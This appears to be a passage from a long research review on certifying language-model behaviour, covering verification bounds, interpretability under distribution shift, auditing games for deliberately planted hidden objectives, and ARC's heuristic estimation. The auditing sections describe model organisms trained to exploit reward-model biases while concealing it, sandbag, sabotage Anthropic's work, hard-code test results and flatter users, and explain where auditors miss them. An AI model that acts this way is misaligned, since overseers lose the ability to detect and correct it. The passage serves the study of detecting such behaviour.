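Ladner and Althoff verified substitutes for components of models with up to a few billion weights, so formal methods can now be applied to parts of real language models. Their guarantees each cover one layer, within a small region of inputs, and do not bound how often the whole model errs. To connect the layers, they would have to show that every possible output of one block lies inside the region verified for the next. For the autoencoder at layer 6 of GPT-2, the verified region is about five times too small.

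Extending the cubic proof to deeper networks may be a bigger difficulty than the amount of computation. The number of operations in the proof grows as v³k², where v is the size of the vocabulary and k is the length of the input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and inputs 1,000 tokens long, that is about 10²⁰ operations before constant factors, a few thousand times fewer than it took to train GPT-3. But the proof would apply only to a one-layer attention network that finds the largest token. Each further layer adds errors that do not cancel in a worst-case argument, and Gross and colleagues call it an open question whether the approach can scale to larger models.

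Language tasks also have no formula for the right answer. A proof could still establish something narrower, such as that a model never produces a certain string on a defined set of prompts. But someone would have to choose the string and the prompts in advance, and a model with a hidden objective could misbehave on other prompts or with other outputs.

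## Predicting how parenthesis classifiers behave on new inputs

The standard bound for a model whose inputs have shifted comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. With the training distribution as the source and the new one as the target, every rule h in a hypothesis class satisfies

target error of h ≤ source error of h + distance + λ,

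plus a small term for estimating the distance from finite samples.

The distance depends on the class. For any two of its rules, compare how often they disagree on the source with how often they disagree on the target. The distance is the largest gap between those two rates for any pair. λ is, as before, the smallest combined error of any single rule on source and target. Call that rule h*. The proof then takes three steps:

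1. On the target, h is wrong at most as often as h* is wrong plus as often as h and h* disagree.
2. On the source, the rate at which h and h* disagree differs from this by at most the distance.
3. On the source, h and h* disagree only where one of them is wrong, so the rate is at most the source error of h plus the source error of h*.

Adding these up gives the bound, since the two errors of h* sum to λ. In the homework example, two thresholds disagree about the students whose grades fall between them, so the distance is the largest change between the two years in the share of students in any range of grades. If the learned threshold is wrong about 5% of last year's students, the distance is 10%, and λ is 15%, then the threshold is wrong about at most 5% + 10% + 15% = 30% of this year's students.

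Ben-David and colleagues approximate the distance without labels by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. Measuring λ requires target labels because it includes the error of h* on the target. They point out that anyone with enough target labels to measure that error accurately would not need to adapt a source classifier. In their experiments, which classified Amazon product reviews as positive or negative, they treated λ as negligible because one rule about positive and negative words probably works for every product. Even so, the distance term alone was well above one half when they moved from book or DVD reviews to clothing reviews.

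Using unlabelled data more cleverly does not solve the problem. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) shows that nobody can estimate target accuracy without some assumption about the shift, because without one the correct labels of the target inputs could be anything. A method that suits one kind of shift can fail under another. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes a consistent estimator of λ, but it needs some target labels.

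### A certificate in two parts

Inspection cannot supply λ, but it might make the distance term unnecessary. Suppose an inspector reads a rule R from the network's internals. The approximation inequality used earlier for short descriptions then gives

target error of the model ≤ target error of R + rate at which the model and R disagree on the target.

A certificate of stability therefore has to establish that the model still follows R on the new inputs and that R is correct there. Only the first is a fact about the model, so evidence that R is correct has to come from target labels or an argument about the world, such as a reason to think the university has not changed its exam.

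Even the claim about the model is difficult to establish, because several rules can fit the same training data. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical translation model trained on data in which all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. One neuron makes the model choose masculine words. It might respond to doctors, which would imply that the model is biased, or to men, which would not, and an inspector can't determine which from the training data or similar examples.

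### Two rules that fit every training string

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to label strings of parentheses as true or false, using training data chosen so that two different rules fit it perfectly. (This is not the Li who proved the theorem about local explanations.) Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from left to right, the closing parentheses never outnumber the opening ones.

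| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Where such strings appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())()` | true | true | training data |
| `((()` | false | false | training data |
| `())(` | true | false | new inputs only |

The two rules agree on every training string and disagree on every new one, so the distance in Ben-David and colleagues' bound is 1 for any class that contains both. This makes the bound vacuous, even if the nesting rule is correct and λ is therefore zero. An in-distribution test set of any size would be equally uninformative.

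Li and colleagues trained 270 models on 200,000 different strings of up to 40 parentheses, repeated five times. The models had one, two or three layers, with two or four attention heads per layer. They also varied in weight decay (a training penalty that keeps weights small), random starting weights and data order. All reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind as the training data. Li and colleagues then gave each model 1,000 new strings that satisfy the counting rule but not the nesting rule, and recorded how many it rejected.

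Sixty-six models accepted every new string, as the counting rule requires, and 61 of these had only one layer. Twenty-eight models rejected at least 90% of the new strings, but only three rejected all of them. Changing only the starting weights or the order of the data sometimes changed the share of rejected strings by more than 90 percentage points. A developer could therefore train the same network twice on the same data, measure the same accuracy both times, and get two models that behave in nearly opposite ways on the new strings.

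### Attention patterns that predict the rule

The model produces its answer at the end-of-string marker. Li and colleagues examined each head's attention weights from that marker to the symbols in the string. They call a symbol a violation if more closing than opening parentheses have appeared by that point. In `())(`, only the third symbol is a violation. A string with even one violation breaks the nesting rule.

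A head tracks violations in a string if its weights on the violations are all higher, or all lower, than its weights on the other symbols. In `())(`, the third symbol is the violation, so the weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1 qualify, as do 0.3, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.35. Li and colleagues call a head hierarchical if it tracks violations in at least 80% of the strings that contain both violations and other symbols. They found two main types. Violation-detecting heads always give violations more weight. Sign-matching heads do so only if the string has more closing than opening parentheses, and otherwise give the other symbols more weight. Among the models with hierarchical heads, 81% had only the sign-matching type.

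A hierarchical head suggests that a model represents nesting and will probably apply the nesting rule. As predicted, 96% of the two- and three-layer models with at least one hierarchical head on familiar strings rejected more than half of the new strings. Lacking such a head was a less reliable sign that a model would not apply the rule, since 32% of the models that rejected more than half of the new strings had none. No one-layer model had a hierarchical head, and none learned the nesting rule.

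Li and colleagues also tested the prediction on held-out models. They scored each method by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen model of another kind. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Information used | Held-out models chosen at random | Held-out training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
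| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the held-out models were chosen at random, knowing how a model had been trained was more useful than looking inside it. In the last column, which is closer to what a certificate needs, the predictor had to rank models that shared a depth and a weight decay after learning from models trained with other settings. Inspection still helped there when training details were almost useless, though it would put more than a quarter of pairs in the wrong order. The general statistics, such as the largest attention weight, don't involve violations, yet they did slightly better than the hierarchical heads, so the human interpretation of the heads was not essential to the prediction.

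### A second population, trained on English

The other population consisted of 79 language models with about 19 million weights each, which had learned to turn statements into questions. In training, "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" becomes "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" A model can get this right by moving the first auxiliary verb to the front (the linear rule) or by moving the auxiliary of the main clause (the hierarchical rule). But for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", the linear rule produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", and the hierarchical rule produces "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

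Li and colleagues looked for attention heads in the first three layers that, just before the model writes the question, place more than 0.2 of their attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences. Fifty-nine models had such a head, and 76% of those models mostly followed the hierarchical rule on new sentences. Of all the models that mostly followed the rule, 85% had such a head.

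Those percentages imply that 53 of the 79 models mostly followed the hierarchical rule. Guessing "hierarchical" for every model would therefore have been right 67% of the time, and finding the head raises the figure only to 76%. The inspection looks worse as a test for certification, because it would have passed 14 of the 26 models that did not follow the rule, a miss rate of 54%. The miss rate was much lower for the parenthesis models. If 120 of the 180 deeper models rejected most of the new strings, for example, it would be about 6%.

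### What the heads do on new strings

A certificate based on a component's function assumes that the component functions the same way on new inputs. Every new parenthesis string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so a sign-matching head should favour the symbols that are not violations. But a quarter of the heads that Li and colleagues had classified as sign-matching on familiar strings switched to favouring violations on the new ones. No violation-detecting head made the opposite switch.

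Evidence from larger models is mixed on whether interpretability findings hold on new kinds of input. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that first appeared in 2024, found that features learned only from text also responded to images of the same concepts. The paper describes this result as cause for optimism but very preliminary, and says an interpretability analysis must hold off-distribution before it can serve as a "test set for safety". Lee and colleagues cite a case in which a feature for refusing requests, found in chat conversations, did not carry over to ordinary web text.

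Li and colleagues then tested whether the heads cause the behaviour that their presence predicts. They forced every head to spread its attention evenly over the string, which removes any tracking of violations. Models with violation-detecting heads became worse at rejecting the new strings, as expected if those heads help apply the nesting rule. But models whose heads were sign-matching on the new strings became better at rejecting them. Models with these heads are therefore more likely to follow the nesting rule, even though the heads themselves suppress it. Sign-matching heads are more common in models trained with weight decay, so Li and colleagues doubt that they are left over from early training. They conjecture that the heads are side effects of learning to nest, or that they malfunction on unfamiliar strings. In the question-formation models, the same intervention changed average behaviour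 by less than one percentage point.

Flattening the attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by an average of only 0.6%. Across models, the effects on familiar and new strings correlated at only 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that a network may contain several backup circuits that compensate for one another on familiar inputs but fail on new ones. An ablation on familiar inputs is therefore weak evidence about whether a component matters on other inputs.

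Some one-layer models followed neither of the two rules. Eighteen of them accepted any new string that begins with an opening parenthesis and rejected the rest. On familiar strings, this first-symbol rule would get half of the false examples wrong, for an overall accuracy of 75%. The models scored above 99% on those strings, so they must have been using something else there. Many other one-layer models seemed to follow the first-symbol rule on new strings at first, then switch to counting. Li and colleagues therefore think that an early circuit survived in the 18 models, and that later training suppressed it only on the inputs covered by that training.

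An inspector who drew candidate rules from the training data would list counting and nesting but omit the first-symbol rule, which doesn't fit that data. The inspector could then correctly identify the circuit that handles every familiar string and still be wrong about how the model handles new ones. All 18 models had been trained without weight decay, and all 60 one-layer models trained with it learned to count.

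### Predicting single answers from causal features

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a language model would answer a given prompt correctly. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has eight billion weights, and chose five tasks whose mechanisms earlier research had at least partly identified.

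In one task, the model has to say whether an item's price lies between two others. It solves this by computing intermediate results, such as whether the price is above the lower limit. Huang and colleagues' best method, counterfactual simulation, uses those results as follows:

1. Find the part of the activations that holds an intermediate result, by swapping candidate parts between pairs of prompts and checking whether the answer changes as the algorithm predicts.
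2. Run the model on a new prompt and copy that part into its runs on several familiar prompts that it answered correctly.
3. If the answers to the familiar prompts change in the way the algorithm predicts, conclude that the model has probably computed the intermediate result properly and answered the new prompt correctly.

They compared this with the model's own confidence and with a probe trained to predict correctness from the activations at the end of the prompt. Each test set contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The scores below are again AUROC, for one of the two shifts that they tried on each task:

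| Task | Shift | Model's accuracy before and after | Best confidence score | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price comparison | different currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Working out which of two people a sentence refers to | different language | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Recalling facts | different worked examples | 90% → 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
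| Multiple-choice exams | distracting text | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Following instructions | rephrased prompt | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method on eight of the ten shifts. The probe scored higher on the price task without any shift, at 0.955, but its score fell sharply when the currency changed. Many features predict correctness on familiar prompts. Huang and colleagues found that the few that still predict it on unfamiliar prompts are mostly those with a causal effect on the answer.

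This does not necessarily contradict Li and colleagues, whose causal tests predicted behaviour on new strings poorly. Huang and colleagues examine the activations that each new prompt produces, so they can check whether the mechanism is working on that prompt, whereas Li and colleagues try to predict the model's behaviour from familiar inputs alone. Counterfactual simulation is therefore better suited to monitoring a model in use than to certifying it before release. It also requires many extra runs of the model for each answer.

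The method also relies on knowing how the model should solve the task. Its advantage was greatest when the algorithm was simple and well understood, and small on multiple-choice exams, where questions on law and algebra share little except their format. Huang and colleagues changed only features that are irrelevant to the right answer, such as the currency symbol. This kept the correct rule the same, so their experiments do not address the part of the certificate that concerns the world.

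### A competition on robust reasoning

Researchers are now trying this kind of prediction on stronger models and harder problems. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition using problems and models from the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for AI systems. Each competitor receives a problem, a model that solves it and a description of a shift, such as changing the side lengths in a geometry problem. The competitor then predicts whether the model will still succeed on altered versions. Mathematicians have written each solution as a short program that computes the new answer, so the organisers can generate as many versions as they like. The program also specifies the correct rule, so the only uncertainty is about how the model behaves.

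The organisers' first baselines, on a model with eight billion weights, show how hard the task is. A probe on the model's activations was right 58.4% of the time and a classifier based on the model's confidence while it reasons was right 69.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. Both figures are uncertain by 7 to 10 percentage points. The website of the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* lists a workshop on 11 December 2026, after the results are validated.

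Štefánik and colleagues consider it intractable to determine whether a model is robust to every possible shift, so each prediction concerns one named set of changes. Their definition of robustness is also lenient. A model counts as not robust only if it fails on a majority of the altered versions, so one that failed on 40% would count as robust, although the organisers plan to leave out unclear cases.

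### From many models to one

The same leniency limits what Li and colleagues' prediction could certify. They count a model as following the nesting rule if it rejects more than half of the new strings, so it could still disagree with the rule on almost half of them. Under the two-part inequality, a correct prediction therefore guarantees only that the model's error is below 50%, even if the nesting rule is certainly right. A more useful certificate would need a small disagreement rate, and few of the 270 models had one.

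The 96% figure also describes a population of models, so a developer who finds a hierarchical head in one new model can use the figure only if that model resembles the 180 behind it. The drop from 0.85 to 0.73 for unfamiliar training settings suggests that even modest differences matter, although the one-layer models also make 0.85 easier to achieve. Li and colleagues expect the analysis to be harder in larger models, where individual heads matter less, and for realistic tasks, where nobody knows the possible rules in advance.

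Li and colleagues had to run their models on the new strings to discover that the heads predict anything. Someone with 1,000 such strings could run the model being certified on them and estimate its rate of disagreement with the nesting rule to within about five percentage points, with 99% confidence. Inspection would save work only if the new inputs were available for the models used to calibrate it but not for the model being certified. If nobody has anticipated the shift, nobody will have the inputs needed to calibrate the inspection.

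A sign that merely accompanies a rule can also easily appear without it. Fourteen question-formation models had the attention pattern but did not mostly follow the hierarchical rule, even though they had not been trained to mislead anyone. Such cases could become much more common if a developer trained models until they passed the inspection, or if a model had a hidden objective. The soundness required of data testers would rule out such cases, but Li and colleagues do not claim to meet that standard. They want to predict behaviour and flag possible failures, and a sign that is right 96% of the time would be valuable for choosing which models to test further.

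*Position* (2026), a paper that argues for studying how models change during training, proposes a stricter check, which is to test whether an interpretation predicts a model's behavior under controlled shifts that preserve the supposed mechanism but break the competing shortcuts. Another option is to change the network to make the premise more likely to hold. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) suggests restricting a model to the internal components that work well on unfamiliar inputs, or rewarding it during training for using them. Weight decay already did something similar for the one-layer parenthesis models, since none of those trained with it relied on the first symbol. But it pushed two-layer models towards nesting and the others towards counting, so it made the models more consistent without ensuring that they learned the correct rule.

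## Searching for a deliberately planted hidden objective

Most of the parenthesis models followed rules that Li and colleagues had written down in advance. An auditor looking for a hidden objective in a language model has no such list, because the objective could be almost anything, and the model may not have a hidden objective at all. Researchers have therefore deliberately planted objectives in models, so that they know the right answer and can check the auditors' conclusions against it.

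Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known test of this kind, published in March 2025 as *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They gave four teams a model with a hidden objective without telling them what the objective was, and three of the teams found it.

### A model trained to please its graders

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second network that scores answers in place of human raters. Reward models have systematic biases, so an answer can score highly without being any better. The planted objective was to exploit those biases without admitting it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model with 70 billion weights. They followed the same three stages, with a simpler training method in the second:

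1. The model trained on invented documents describing 52 biases. According to these documents, for example, reward models prefer answers that recommend a film or give a country's population in parentheses.
2. Further training rewarded the model for exploiting the biases, but the researchers removed every example that involved five of them.
3. A final round of training taught the model not to reveal its objective under questioning.

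The model also exploited the five biases that the researchers had left out. This is the main evidence that it had an objective and not just a collection of separate habits.

Marks and colleagues found that their model sometimes revealed something about the biases when it wrote outside its usual role. This happened in 1.2% of samples when it wrote the user's next message, and in 11.4% when it continued a third-person description of an assistant. In the replication, both figures were close to zero.

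Sparse autoencoders were among the tools that worked. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams in the original game identified the objective by inspecting which features were active. But Marks and colleagues had trained their autoencoder on the planted documents, which may have made the relevant features easier to find.

The replication used a standard autoencoder. Sheshadri and colleagues ranked its features by how active they were at the start of the model's answers and examined the top 20. One was active wherever the model exploited a bias and on the planted documents, but also on chemistry terms and other technical text. Its meaning would not have been obvious to someone who didn't already know the objective, and the researchers are unsure whether finding it would have helped an auditing team.

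People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) describes an investigator agent, a language model with auditing tools, that can play it repeatedly. The agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when a further step pooled the findings of many agents. The researchers had used this game to develop the agent, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

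Anthropic found that interpretability and searching the training data by meaning were key to the agent's success. Behaviour alone was therefore not enough for the agent to win reliably. The data search probably had an unusual advantage here, because the training data included documents that spell out the biases. If an objective arose by accident, there would be no such documents to find.

### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

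Auditing a single model gives little evidence of how often audits succeed. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, some flatter every user, and some give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The researchers taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it. They also trained the models not to admit the behaviour, using two methods, one more effective than the other.

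The auditor is an agent that runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model. It chats with the suspect model, uses one extra tool if it has one, and then submits ten guesses. A run succeeds if any guess matches the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each model with each tool. These are some of the average success rates:

| Extra tool | Uses the model's internals | Success rate |
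|---|---|---|
| Continuing raw text, with automatically generated prompts | no | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with automatically generated prompts | no | 53.2% |
| None (chat only) | no | 35.5% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated testing tool | no | 30.9% |
| Adjusting activations to make the model more honest | yes | 22.3% |

Internal tools helped mainly with the easier models. The five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the less effective concealment training. They lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with the more effective training.

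Some behaviours did show up clearly inside the models. In one group, trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, the agent identified the behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder. But it succeeded in 15 with a tool that fixed the opening words of the model's answers and needed no access to its internals. Other models had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The autoencoder found relevant features, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code and failed to draw the right conclusion.

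In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of one model, each with a known behaviour, and then trained a single small set of extra weights that makes any of the copies describe what it has learned. With this adapter, the AuditBench agent succeeded in 59% of runs. In their comparison, the next-best tool reached 53% and the best tool that examines internals reached 44%. The current version of *AuditBench* reports 58.0% for text continuation, so the adapter's lead is now small.

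Shenoy and colleagues also attached the adapter to the replicated reward-model exploiter. Across 100 questions, the model's answers described 16 of the 52 biases as its own, compared with two without the adapter. The answers never mentioned the objective behind all the biases, which was to score well with reward models.

Some audits may fail because the behaviour was poorly planted, not because of the auditor. *AuditBench* also includes versions based on a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, and *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of these before testing a new auditing method. To qualify, a model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of its responses to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than the original Qwen3-14B. Seven of the 13 qualified. The new method worked on all seven, but this success rate applies only to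 models that already showed their behaviour clearly.

### Finding, naming and ruling out

In the replication, researchers used an autoencoder to find the trace of an objective they had planted themselves. The teams in the original game and the AuditBench agent had the harder job of identifying an objective they did not know, although they had good reason to believe one existed. A developer who wants to use a guarantee that assumes no hidden objective has to rule out every such objective in a model that may well have none.

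The guarantee assumes that the model has no hidden objective, and auditors can establish this only by ruling such objectives out. If they find one, the assumption is false for that model and the guarantee doesn't apply. The finding is useful, but it doesn't give the developer a bound. If the developer then retrains the model to remove the objective, someone has to rule out hidden objectives in the new model.

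Ruling out a hidden objective also requires a different kind of evidence from finding one, because a single clear transcript can prove that the objective exists but not that it is absent. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two benign models. An automated tool generated about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher then had two hours to review the results.

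The researcher classified all five models correctly. The tool's own summaries and scores had singled out only one saboteur, because clear evidence in individual conversations was lost among thousands of others. The researcher put the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs, but was much less certain about the benign models and could say only that their chance was below 50%.

The rules of the sandbagging game had a similar asymmetry. To win, the auditors had to give each sandbagging model at least a 90% probability of sandbagging, but they only had to keep each benign model at or below 50%. In the first phase, after up to 160 person-hours, they still missed one of the two sandbagging models and flagged all three benign ones. In the second phase, they were free to train the models and found the sandbagging model they had missed, but they classified only two of the five models correctly.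 *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* notes that earlier blind games, such as the one by Marks and colleagues, did not include benign models designed to look suspicious. The paper also warns that ten models and one team of auditors are too few for estimating detection rates.

AuditBench can't measure false alarms, because all its models have a planted behaviour. Its agent always submits ten guesses, so it would presumably report ten behaviours even in a model with none planted. The few false-alarm figures that exist are discouraging. When Shenoy and colleagues attached their adapter to the two sandbagging models, 33.0% of the responses described some kind of sandbagging, but so did 15.8% of the responses from AuditBench models that do not sandbag. When the adapter was attached to the original model, many of the behaviours reported were false and copied from the adapter's training. Models can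 also make false confessions without an adapter. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 22 yes-or-no questions to an unmodified Llama 3.3 70B, which falsely confessed on four of them, including to having a hidden objective.

Suppose a better auditor could identify all 14 AuditBench behaviours every time and never reported a hidden behaviour in a model without one. If it found nothing in a new model, we could be fairly confident that the model had none of those 14 behaviours, at least in the form the researchers had planted. We would know much less about a fifteenth, because nobody had measured how often the auditor would miss it. Anthropic says that the range of possible behaviours far exceeds what researchers can test by hand. Automated auditors can test many more, but they still sample from a set that nobody has listed.

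Failing to find a planted behaviour is some evidence that there is none, and the evidence is stronger when the search would probably have found one. An auditor with a 58% success rate misses the planted behaviour in 42% of runs, even when it gets ten guesses and every model has one. A clean result from such an auditor is therefore only weak evidence that a model has no planted behaviour.

### From planted objectives to natural ones

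Developers are mainly worried about objectives that nobody planted, but there are reasonable arguments for expecting results from planted objectives to carry over. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* recommends creating test models through a process that could plausibly produce the real problem. If the two kinds of model have roughly the same training history, their internal representations should roughly match. The post's example is a model that becomes misaligned more broadly after learning to cheat on its training tasks. Anthropic's automated red-teaming agent discovered seven of ten planted behaviours and also found unplanted ones in Claude 4, such as conversations that drift into what the company calls "spiritual bliss".

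Objectives that arise naturally might even be easier to find than planted ones. The sandbagging models were trained directly to underperform, so they had no need to reason about it in writing. A model that sandbagged for its own reasons might leave more visible evidence, although it might also resist detection more flexibly.

The case against transfer is that an objective that developed gradually over the whole of training could be much more diffuse than a planted one. Researchers usually plant behaviours by fine-tuning a finished model on a small, concentrated data set, which changes only a small and readable part of the model's representations. Sheshadri and colleagues list this as a limitation of *AuditBench*.

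Szablewski and colleagues tested this concern. They planted three harmless quirks in two small models of about a billion weights each: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that each quirk appeared about equally often under every method. The most realistic method included the quirk in the data for one stage of the model's original training.

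One of the detection tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average across the directly trained models, but only 10.8% of the time in those trained by the most realistic method. The rate was also low, at 16.3%, for models that had learned the quirk by imitating another model's answers. The tools generally worked best when they could compare a model with a version from before the quirk, but many real models have no natural version of that kind.

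The quirks were harmless and the models far smaller than those that companies release, so the exact figures may not carry over. But the results are strong evidence that a tool's detection rate depends on the model it is tested on. The rate varied with the quirk, the base model, the training data and the training method, and a training method that made quirks easy to detect in one case often made them hard to detect in another. Szablewski and colleagues also expect quirks from earlier stages of training to be harder to detect, and an objective that arises naturally could well start in those stages.

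Shenoy and colleagues' adapter shows a similar drop. When they planted two AuditBench behaviours after training the adapter, the models described them in 22% and 26% of responses. When the behaviours were already in the model before the adapter was trained, the rates were 8% and 10%. A natural objective in a released model would be closer to the second case, since it would also be there before the adapter was trained.

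These results suggest that success rates on planted objectives overstate how well internal tools would find natural ones. Nobody can say by how much, because that would require a set of natural objectives that auditors had already found by other means.

### What exactly has to be absent

To check that a model has no hidden objective, an auditor needs to know what counts as one. AuditBench's 14 behaviours include growing more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on, which is more a habit than a goal. The closest thing to a working definition comes from the five biases omitted from training in the reward-model experiments. By that definition, a model has an objective if it acts to advance it in situations where training never rewarded it for doing so. When Sheshadri and colleagues trained a version of their model only to imitate high-scoring answers, it did not extend its behaviour to those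 five biases, so by this test it had learned habits rather than an objective.

The test works because the researchers had a particular objective in mind and could predict what it would lead the model to do in new situations. To show in the same way that a model has no hidden objective, an auditor would have to test for every possible one. The definition is also vague about where to draw the line, since a model might exploit only two of the five biases. "Hidden" is relative too, because an objective stops being hidden once ordinary tests can reveal it.

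Researchers also can't be sure which models have no hidden objective. *Did you lie?* treats Llama's confession as false because nobody had planted an objective in the model, which is sensible but doesn't prove the confession false. One of Treutlein and colleagues' benign models, acting as a monitor, gave a clearly false and misleading report. The auditor could not confirm any other clear case of sabotage and classified the model as benign. Without models known to be free of hidden objectives, researchers can estimate a false-alarm rate only by assuming that some models are.

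Learning theorists solved a similar problem with data testers by weakening the premise to what the proof needed. A comparable premise for a network would be that no feature of a given type influences its outputs on a particular task. For example, Treutlein and colleagues' saboteur models had learned to do worse work when the task belonged to Anthropic. Without having to define an objective, a developer could check whether any feature representing "this is Anthropic's work" affects the quality of the code a model writes.

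Researchers can already run part of such a check. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) planted three objectives in each of two models. These included promoting a fictional dessert brand and arguing for Ptolemy's account of planetary motion. The study then trained a sparse autoencoder for each objective and looked for features that were much more active when the model pursued that objective. Strongly suppressing those features reduced the share of responses showing the objective from 100% to zero, and responses to the control prompts still showed no sign of it.

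A developer trying to show that a model has no hidden objective would hope for the opposite result, for example that suppressing the feature for "Anthropic's work" changed none of 10,000 outputs on randomly chosen tasks. By the same calculation as for a test set, the developer could then be 99% confident that suppressing the feature affects fewer than 0.046% of outputs on such tasks. This claim has a known failure probability, unlike a general declaration that the model has no hidden objective. But it applies only to tasks from the same distribution, so, like a test set result, it can miss rare triggers and doesn't cover shifted inputs.

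The result would cover only the features the developer had found. The feature atlases used autoencoders trained on text in which the planted objectives were already visible, and a developer looking for an unknown objective would have no such text. As Ladner and Althoff warned, an autoencoder can match a model closely and still have no feature for an unsafe concept. Pessimal ablation could in principle cover whatever the autoencoder misses, but the resulting bound would probably be vacuous for a language model.

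The narrower premise could also be false for an innocent model. A well-behaved coding assistant should recognise Anthropic's code to follow the company's conventions, so suppressing that feature would change its outputs too. The developer would have to show that the feature never makes the code worse, which requires someone who can judge the code. The saboteurs also did some damage in coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which a check on this one feature could miss.

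## Estimating a network's behaviour from its weights

An auditor looking for a hidden objective has to guess what it might be. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI alignment, hopes to avoid this by estimating what a model does instead of which goals it has. For example, the estimate might be the probability that the model causes a catastrophe on inputs from some distribution. ARC wants to calculate this from the weights, even if nobody has ever seen the model cause a catastrophe. A hidden objective that made a catastrophe likely would raise the estimate even if nobody had guessed the objective.

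The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of the agenda, describes a plan with four steps:

1. Watch the model's training and record structure as it appears in the weights.
2. Convert that structure into advice for a program that estimates the model's behaviour.
3. Give the program a description of the inputs, and estimate the probability of catastrophe.
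4. Train the model further to bring the estimate down.

So far, ARC's estimators work well mainly on networks with random weights, where there is no such structure to record.

### The presumption of independence

Gross and colleagues' proofs became loose because a proof has to allow for the possibility that all the small errors point the same way. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that this makes proofs unworkable for large networks in the long term, because it is hard to prove that something has no structure. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros. But if we treat the digits as random, we can estimate a tenth and revise the estimate if someone finds a pattern.

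ARC calls an argument of this kind a heuristic explanation. It relies mainly on the presumption of independence, which treats two quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection. If one neuron is active on 1% of inputs and another on 2%, the presumption gives an estimate that both are active on 0.02%. If both turn out to respond to the same word, the estimate is revised. The presumption also implies that small errors with no known connection will mostly cancel.

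ARC has tried this on the maximum-finding transformer that Gross and colleagues studied. ARC's argument roughly follows their cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them, and its estimates are much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proved bounds are. However, unlike a valid lower bound, a heuristic estimate can exceed the true accuracy.

### Surprise accounting

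It is easy to invent an explanation after the fact, so ARC needs a way to tell good ones from bad ones. Its proposal, surprise accounting, measures in bits how much an explanation leaves to luck. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, and

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the phenomenon given the explanation.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight yes-or-no inputs. It looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs. Someone with no explanation would give each output a 50% chance of being TRUE, so the total is 256 bits. Noticing patterns in the circuit reduces it:

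| What the explanation points out | Bits for the explanation | Bits left to luck | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

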